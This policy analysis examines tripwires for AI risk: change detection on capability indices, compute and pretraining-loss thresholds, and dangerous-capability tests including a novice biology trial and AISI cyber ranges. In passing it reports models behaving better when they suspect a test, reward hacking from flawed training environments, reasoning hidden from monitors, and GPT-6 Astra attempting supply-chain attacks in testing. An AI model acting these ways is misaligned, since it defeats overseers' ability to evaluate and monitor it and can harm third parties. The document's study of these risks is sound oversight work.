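To detect a speed-up in AI progress, a regulator would choose a normal quarterly gain on some index and a faster gain that would be worrying, then take the midpoint of the two. Each quarter, the regulator would subtract the midpoint from the actual gain and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it became negative. The regulator would raise an alarm when the total passed a fixed threshold. Slower quarters soon offset a random fast one, but a lasting speed-up keeps raising the total. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later warnings.

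In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how good this trade-off can be. When false alarms are rare, the shortest delay that any method can guarantee in the worst case is roughly

delay = ln(T) / I

where T is the average time between false alarms and I is the information in each observation. If the noise follows a bell curve, I is the square of the change in pace divided by twice the square of the noise.

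Suppose quarterly gains rise from 2 points to 3.75, close to the proportion by which Epoch AI estimates progress sped up in 2024. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so about a third of quarters differ from the average by more than that. The information per quarter is 1.75² / (2 × 2²), or 0.38. If the regulator accepts one false alarm every 40 quarters, the formula gives a delay of 3.69 / 0.38, or about 9.6 quarters, which is nearly two and a half years.

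The formula overestimates the delay here because it is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than one every ten years. A correction by the statistician David Siegmund gives a delay of about five quarters for the same false-alarm rate. The table shows both figures for several invented cases.

| Quarterly gain rises from 2 to | Noise | Quarters between false alarms | Delay by Lorden's formula (quarters) | Delay with Siegmund's correction (quarters) |
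|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 2 | 40 | 9.6 | 5 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 8 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 1 | 40 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 4 | 40 | 38.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 29.5 | 10 |

A regulator who accepts a false alarm every two years instead of every ten cuts the corrected delay by more than half. This is worthwhile if an alarm only starts a review, but not if it stops a company from training models. Noise affects the delay just as much. When benchmarks become too easy for the best models, the models' scores become less certain, so the alarm comes later at the very time capability is reaching new levels.

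Ho and colleagues were more optimistic. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of pace within two to three months. Lorden's formula implies that a delay that short, at the same false-alarm rate, would require about twelve times as much information per quarter as the first case in the table. Data from many developers and benchmarks might supply some of that. But the simulations contained a single abrupt change of pace, and they caution that real accelerations may be more gradual.

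The calculation also assumes that the regulator already knows the normal pace, the noise and the size of the change to look for, but Anthropic had only a handful of record-setting models from which to estimate its old trend. Past index scores can also change when researchers add data. Between July and September, Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5, although the model had not changed.

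It is also hard to tell a jump from a faster trend with CUSUM. With Siegmund's correction, the alarm line in the first case is about 4.4 points. One quarter with a gain six points above normal would cross it at once, even if progress then returned to its old pace. That is acceptable for a review trigger, because a large jump is worth a review anyway, but the alarm isn't proof that the next model will arrive sooner.

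Whether a delay of a year or more is tolerable depends on how long it takes to respond. One way to shorten the delay is to watch the inputs to AI research as well as the finished models. METR suggested that Anthropic track its research spending and its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power required falls about sixfold each year. If a company's own figure began to fall faster, the company would see the change before it had a new model to test.

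Outsiders, however, would not know that the pace was changing. Anthropic removed many of its leading indicators of acceleration from the public version of its August report because they were sensitive. A regulator who wants the earliest warning needs a legal right to see such figures, because better statistics on public scores can't replace them.

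## Can the compute or loss of a training run serve as a tripwire?

Regulators could get an early warning, before anyone has tested a finished model, from two figures that companies already have: training compute and pretraining loss. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and most frontier AI laws rely on it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for limits on AI development. Both are much easier to measure than skill at hacking or research. But neither is dangerous in itself, so each works as a tripwire only if it changes in step with the abilities people fear.

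### Why lawmakers chose compute

When lawmakers began writing these rules, training compute largely determined what a model could do. Ansari (2026) recounts in *Beyond Training* that the most capable models then came from a few very long training runs at a few large laboratories.

A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, because training a standard language model takes about

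6 × parameters × tokens

operations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and only those it uses for each token count. For every token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to learn from the result. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text would need 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the line in California's SB 53. The formula leaves out later training, which the developer has to add.

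A run of that size is also hard to hide, and the data centre's owner would know about it. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 25,000 of them would take almost four months to reach 10^26 operations. They would draw tens of megawatts, and at $2 an hour per chip the run would cost about $140 million.

### From a White House order to state law

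President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report training runs to the government. No model above the threshold was released before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later.

After the order ended, California used the same number in SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act followed. The Center for Data Innovation says there is no strong technical basis for these definitions. It also says that New York's law originally applied only if the computing had cost at least $100 million, and that it covered distilled models, which developers make by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

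Dropping the cost floor probably did no harm. With the floor in place, if chips did three times as much work per dollar, the $140 million run would cost about $46 million and fall outside the law, although the model would be the same. Dropping the distillation clause was a greater loss, because distillation is one of the easiest ways to get a capable model without a large training run.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 has neither provision, so training compute alone determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, however capable it is.

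### How a fixed line goes wrong

The first problem is that the line can cover too many models. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation was still citing a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models would have passed the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number nearly doubling every year. A law written for a handful of exceptional systems would then mostly cover systems that are no longer exceptional.

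That projection may turn out too high because frontier models may need less compute than it assumes, which would make the line less useful as a tripwire. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure covers later training as well as pretraining.

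Some of the best models in the world are apparently not "frontier models" under the laws that use that term. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if any of its models is above the compute threshold, because some of the law's duties apply to the company. Others apply to the model. A developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it is a frontier model. Anthropic publishes reports on its smaller models too, though the law doesn't require it to.

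"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. That seems likely, though Nesov's figures for particular models are guesses. Nesov also doubted backslashN's conclusion that the news was very bad for treaties that would limit AI by monitoring computing power. If a dangerous ability first took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and better methods have since cut that by two-thirds, it still takes 10^26 FLOP, which is a big, visible training run. This is a fair point, but the methods are still improving, so the compute needed may fall further.

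The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. The table starts with a model that needed exactly 10^26 FLOP when the executive order came out. It shows how the required compute falls at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, and at a slower rate for comparison.

| Date | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
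|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| October 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to train such a model would also fall below the EU's lower threshold after 15 months. At the slower rate, this would take 25 months. These rates are averages over many models, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than the compute needed for general ability.

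Developers can also stay below the compute threshold without any new discovery. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using much more compute when the model runs. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the compute used for fine-tuning together with that of the original training run.

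The legal threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover heavy computation at the time of use, and neither does any other compute threshold that Ansari surveyed. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so one with 100 billion parameters that works through 50 million tokens uses roughly 10^19 operations. That is a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, yet the AI Security Institute found that token budgets of this size let models solve hacking tasks they had failed with smaller ones. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative, and the ratio surely differs between tasks.

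### Compute as a first filter

Compute can still be useful for a narrower purpose. Its defenders mostly want to use it to identify, early and with little effort, the developers a regulator should question. Ansari accepts it as a pre-screen, as do Pistillo and colleagues, who also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Sara Hooker is more critical, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and does not always run in the same direction.

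Hooker's objection is strong against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger, but much weaker against one that uses it as a filter. If a company that crosses the threshold only has to run some tests and report the results, a false alarm takes up a few weeks of staff time. A miss is worse, because nobody examines the model. The threshold for a filter should therefore be low. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, which would still exempt small firms from the paperwork. But on the sixfold estimate, a tenfold cut makes up for only 15 months of progress, so legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

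A legislature could instead define the frontier by comparison with the best models of the day, as the EU already does when it defines "high-impact capabilities". Such a line would need less upkeep and would keep the group of frontier models small however fast the field moves. The drawback is that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2029, when it will be well behind the frontier and perhaps cheap enough for anyone to run. A relative line makes sense for dangers where defenders also benefit from newer models. That may be true of software flaws, if companies install the fixes. Pathogens are a harder case, because even with better models, people still have to be vaccinated.

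A threshold could also be based on a developer's finances. SB 53 does this in part, by reserving its strictest duties for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could build a dangerous model, so spending on AI research would be a better guide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. A duty on any company that spends, say, a billion dollars a year on AI research would cover all of this work, including models the company never sells. It would miss a small firm that fine-tunes a powerful model somebody else has released.

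The most direct option is to define the category by what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation draw up such a definition with industry and update it regularly. Capability is the right thing to target, but developers could not know before training whether the law would apply, and someone would have to test every candidate model to find out. Regulators would therefore still need an easy way to choose which models to test. California's November recommendations might avoid part of the problem, because in them the Governor called for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. If "all" is meant literally, the exact compute threshold would matter much less.

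### What pretraining loss measures

Compute is an input, and better methods get more out of it. Loss is an output, so it captures those improvements, at least the ones that affect pretraining. During pretraining a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. If it gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which means it is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

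*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this number tracks the main source of progress in AI. On this view, intelligence comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text, and most other techniques only make use of it. The measure is a single number that does not reach a ceiling the way exam scores do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks and may pick up bad habits.

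OpenAI published its own scores for the first time with the essay. *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the newest models score below 0.8. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is equivalent to a fall from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. The drop looks small, but it covers the progress from early ChatGPT to new results on open mathematical problems.

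Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the score reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects that, in that range, today's methods of checking a model's aims will work less well and models will notice more often that they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

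That window may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the unreleased model's successors keep to the newer pace, they will reach 0.7 about two and a half months after November and 0.68 about four months after. At the old pace, reaching 0.7 would have taken 17 months. An extrapolation from less than a year of data is shaky, but anyone who wants a limit in that range has little time to agree on one.

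Capability indices have not sped up nearly as much as the loss has, and researchers disagree about why. Perhaps the later stages of training have yet to exploit the stronger base models. It is also possible that a given drop in loss now buys less. Toby Ord suspects that the bend is partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured loss on its own code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

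The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found, described earlier, gives some support to the idea that loss predicts when abilities appear, but they identified it only after seeing the results. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, who points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A regulator could say that no earlier model had reached 0.7, but not which abilities a model at that level would have.

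### One scale for every developer

Published loss scores can't support a common limit because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose one company splits a thousand words into 1,300 tokens and another splits the same words into 1,700. If their models predict the passage equally well overall, and the first has a loss of 0.76 per token, the second has a loss of about 0.58. Any fixed limit on loss per token would stop the second company much sooner.

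This is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Choosing a text to test the models on is harder. OpenAI's test set comes from its own code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors, and a public text may already be in everyone's training data. An outside body could keep a secret collection of new writing and run each company's base model on it, but it would need access to models that companies guard closely.

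On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took the idea further by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The proposal is an if-then commitment, since a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

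### Similar loss, very different ability

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures. The article called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

Most obviously, loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

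| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was 12 points better. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) points out that Anthropic also did not test everyone's models under the same conditions. But comparing models from the same company avoids the problem of different text, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for different test conditions to explain. Mowshowitz had noticed the same pattern in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss even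 though they came out nearly three years apart.

These examples come mostly from the years when developers first applied reinforcement learning on a large scale, which might have been a one-off gain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for a continuing one. The study took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model on a scale that does not depend on how the developer splits text. It then fitted a formula of the form

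ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

in which c is how fast scores rise while loss stays the same. The answer was 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. So models with the same loss still improved about 52% as fast as the frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which is mild evidence against Ord's worry.

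If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. A gain of 20 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take almost three years instead of one and a half. Ivanov says this slowdown may be well worth having. But progress would continue, so a safeguard that was adequate when the cap took effect could be inadequate two years later, even if every developer complied.

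Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over exactly, and the real figure could well be higher. The developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, all the money and talent that now go into pretraining would move to the stages the cap doesn't cover.

### What a cap would encourage

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could cheat, or do something short of cheating, to make the loss look worse. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer can let it rise with almost no harm to its business. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train towards a goal besides prediction, or test on text in a slightly unfamiliar format, and the finished product might be just as good. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does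 occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder. Kaplan argues that a company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This is broadly right, though a company could also test its model with too little effort, as earlier sections described.

The third drawback is the most serious if it is true. Kaplan thinks a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very intense reinforcement learning, and that these could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks a model practises on. A flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to maximise rewards rather than do what people want. In support, Anthropic released results from automated checks for misaligned behaviour in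 four models that went through later training together. The scores, where lower is better, fell as the base models got stronger: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better partly because it suspected one. The comparison is also between strong and weak base models after similar later training, so it doesn't show what happens when a company trains a weak base model much harder, which is what Kaplan warns about.

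Low loss also carries a real risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when someone asks it to. The reply is that monitoring models will improve too, because they benefit from the same pretraining. They may, but even a better monitor cannot read reasoning that the other model has not written down. It is hard to say on present evidence whether low loss or heavy reinforcement learning is more dangerous, and each of the two companies has a commercial interest in limits that suit its own methods.

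Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three things to watch: general ability once all training is finished, skill at evading monitors, and how much of AI development is done by AI systems. Independent evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as staff and could test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research, so that someone can test it first.

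The strength of the objection about gaming depends a good deal on what happens when a model crosses the line. A company has a strong reason to make its loss look worse if a low figure means it must stop training, but much less reason if evaluators would only come in a few weeks early. If crossing the line only led to closer scrutiny, regulators could use a compute line to decide which companies to watch, and evaluators could treat an unexpected fall in loss as a sign that the next model needs testing before reinforcement learning begins. The evaluators would still need tests that can show whether the model is dangerous.

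## Do tests for dangerous capabilities give a clear signal?

Most developers' safety frameworks assume that these tests give a clear signal, because they rely on if-then commitments (if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place). Such commitments suit gradual progress, since people who disagree about when models will be able to do X can still agree in advance on what to do about it. But testers have to be able to tell when a model can do X, and they have found this much harder for biological weapons than for hacking.

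### A promise with a tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The worry is that an AI model could serve as the expert adviser a would-be attacker lacks. The tripwire is the ability to advise such a person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. If a model has that ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain it. A developer who can't do both should not release or even keep the model.

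The ideal test would give the model and some basic equipment to capable people with no relevant training, ask them to make a biological or chemical weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. This test would be too dangerous to run. The closest substitute is a laboratory trial using a harmless task of similar difficulty, but such trials are slow and expensive. Testers therefore rely mostly on tests that are much easier to run, such as exam questions about biology and chemistry.

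An easy test is good for ruling out a dangerous ability but bad for confirming one. A model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't guide a novice through real laboratory work, but a model that can answer them may still be little use there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and a model with the ability would pass the test 99% of the time. As long as only 5% of harmless models pass, a fail cuts the chance to about 0.1% and a pass raises it to 69%. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance only from 10% to 10.4%.

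*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) anticipated this and proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no practical test could show whether it was, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest a model is nearing the tripwire.

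### From an acceptable risk to a capability

The example does not show how much help is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving the answer from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

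The next step is a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm. It shows which ability would push the risk over the limit, and so becomes the capability threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

Suppose a government will accept an added risk of one in 10,000 a year that a novice carries out a biological attack with a particular model's help. Suppose also that analysts expect ten novices a year to make a serious attempt, and think one in a hundred would get past every obstacle except making the agent. If the model raises a novice's chance of making the agent by d, the added risk is about 10 × 0.01 × d, or 0.1d. This risk reaches the government's limit when d is 0.001, so the capability threshold is an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in a novice's chance of making the agent.

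All of these numbers are invented, and real analysts would have to guess them too. If a hundred people tried each year instead of ten, the threshold would be ten times lower. It would also be practically impossible to measure, because a trial would need more than 20,000 novices in each group to tell a success rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%.

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and that companies have an incentive to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Setting a risk threshold is still useful, because a company that has stated how much risk it will accept can't easily decide later that whatever it measured is fine. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable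 level of risk, which the California legislature avoided doing in SB 53.

### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic put the if-then idea into practice in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. The policy sorted safeguards into levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

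The third level mainly concerned people with modest resources and expertise who might want chemical or biological weapons. For this level, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched on the third-level safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that a model was capable enough to require them.

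The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act. When it published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly failed. Thresholds set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't say for certain whether they had passed it. It could act on this uncertain evidence itself, but the evidence was a weak basis for asking others to act.

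Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and the company will publicly grade its own progress on them. Every three to six months, Anthropic will also publish a risk report that considers its models' abilities together with threats and safeguards, and outside experts will review the report in some circumstances. These reports move the policy closer to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, but they rate risks in words such as "low", so there is still no number to check.

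A company has an obvious interest in concluding that an expensive promise was unclear. Anthropic gives two other reasons for the change, a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher levels alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that no company can currently secure a model against the most capable states. So ambiguity was only part of the problem, and it didn't stop Anthropic from acting at the third level, where the safeguards were affordable.

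Developers can change their capability thresholds as well as their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may well be better, but if a model falls short of a threshold that its developer has just revised, outsiders need to see both versions to know whether the model would have reached the old one.

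### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic's main example of an ambiguous signal is biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

To learn more, Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which it doesn't name. It is probably the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), since one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found. This trial comes close to the harmless stand-in that Karnofsky described.

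The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received no instructions and had to work out which materials to use. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

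Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. Too few people succeeded to tell whether AI helped, as the figures are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to AI multiplying them by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial was too small. If AI had raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

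The detailed results look somewhat better for the AI group. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. That analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is the best available estimate of a modest effect.

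The participants may not have got the most out of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial's results depended on both the models' abilities and the novices' skill in using them, and novices may become more skilled.

AI seems to help much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, some of which took up to 13 hours, and found that the models helped substantially. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, since doing laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do. But a developer would probably have classed its models as dangerous if it had looked only at the computer study, and as safe if it had looked only at the laboratory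 trial.

The laboratory result was also out of date when it was published. Developers launched four frontier models while the trial was running, according to an account by one of its researchers for METR (2026). Participants received GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

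Still, an inconclusive trial can be informative. Several experts lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that people's forecasts of biological risk moved noticeably closer together once they knew the result and had seen one another's forecasts. The trial also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. A later trial that finds a much larger effect will be easier to interpret.

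### A network is either compromised or not

Tests of hacking have given much clearer results. The UK's AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

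Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, and warned that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

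The new range didn't stay hard for long. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the range in every completed run. The table compares these results with those of earlier models. The counts for the later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5 come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

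| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
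| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

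OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a Critical rating. AISI said in December that its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

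### Why hacking gave a clearer answer

A hacking test can be almost the same as a real attack. A simulated network runs real software, and a model that takes it over has done most of what a criminal would want. The biology trial had to be much less realistic. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, used a harmless virus and split the work into separate tasks, so even a participant who completed every task would not have shown that a novice could carry out a real project from start to finish.

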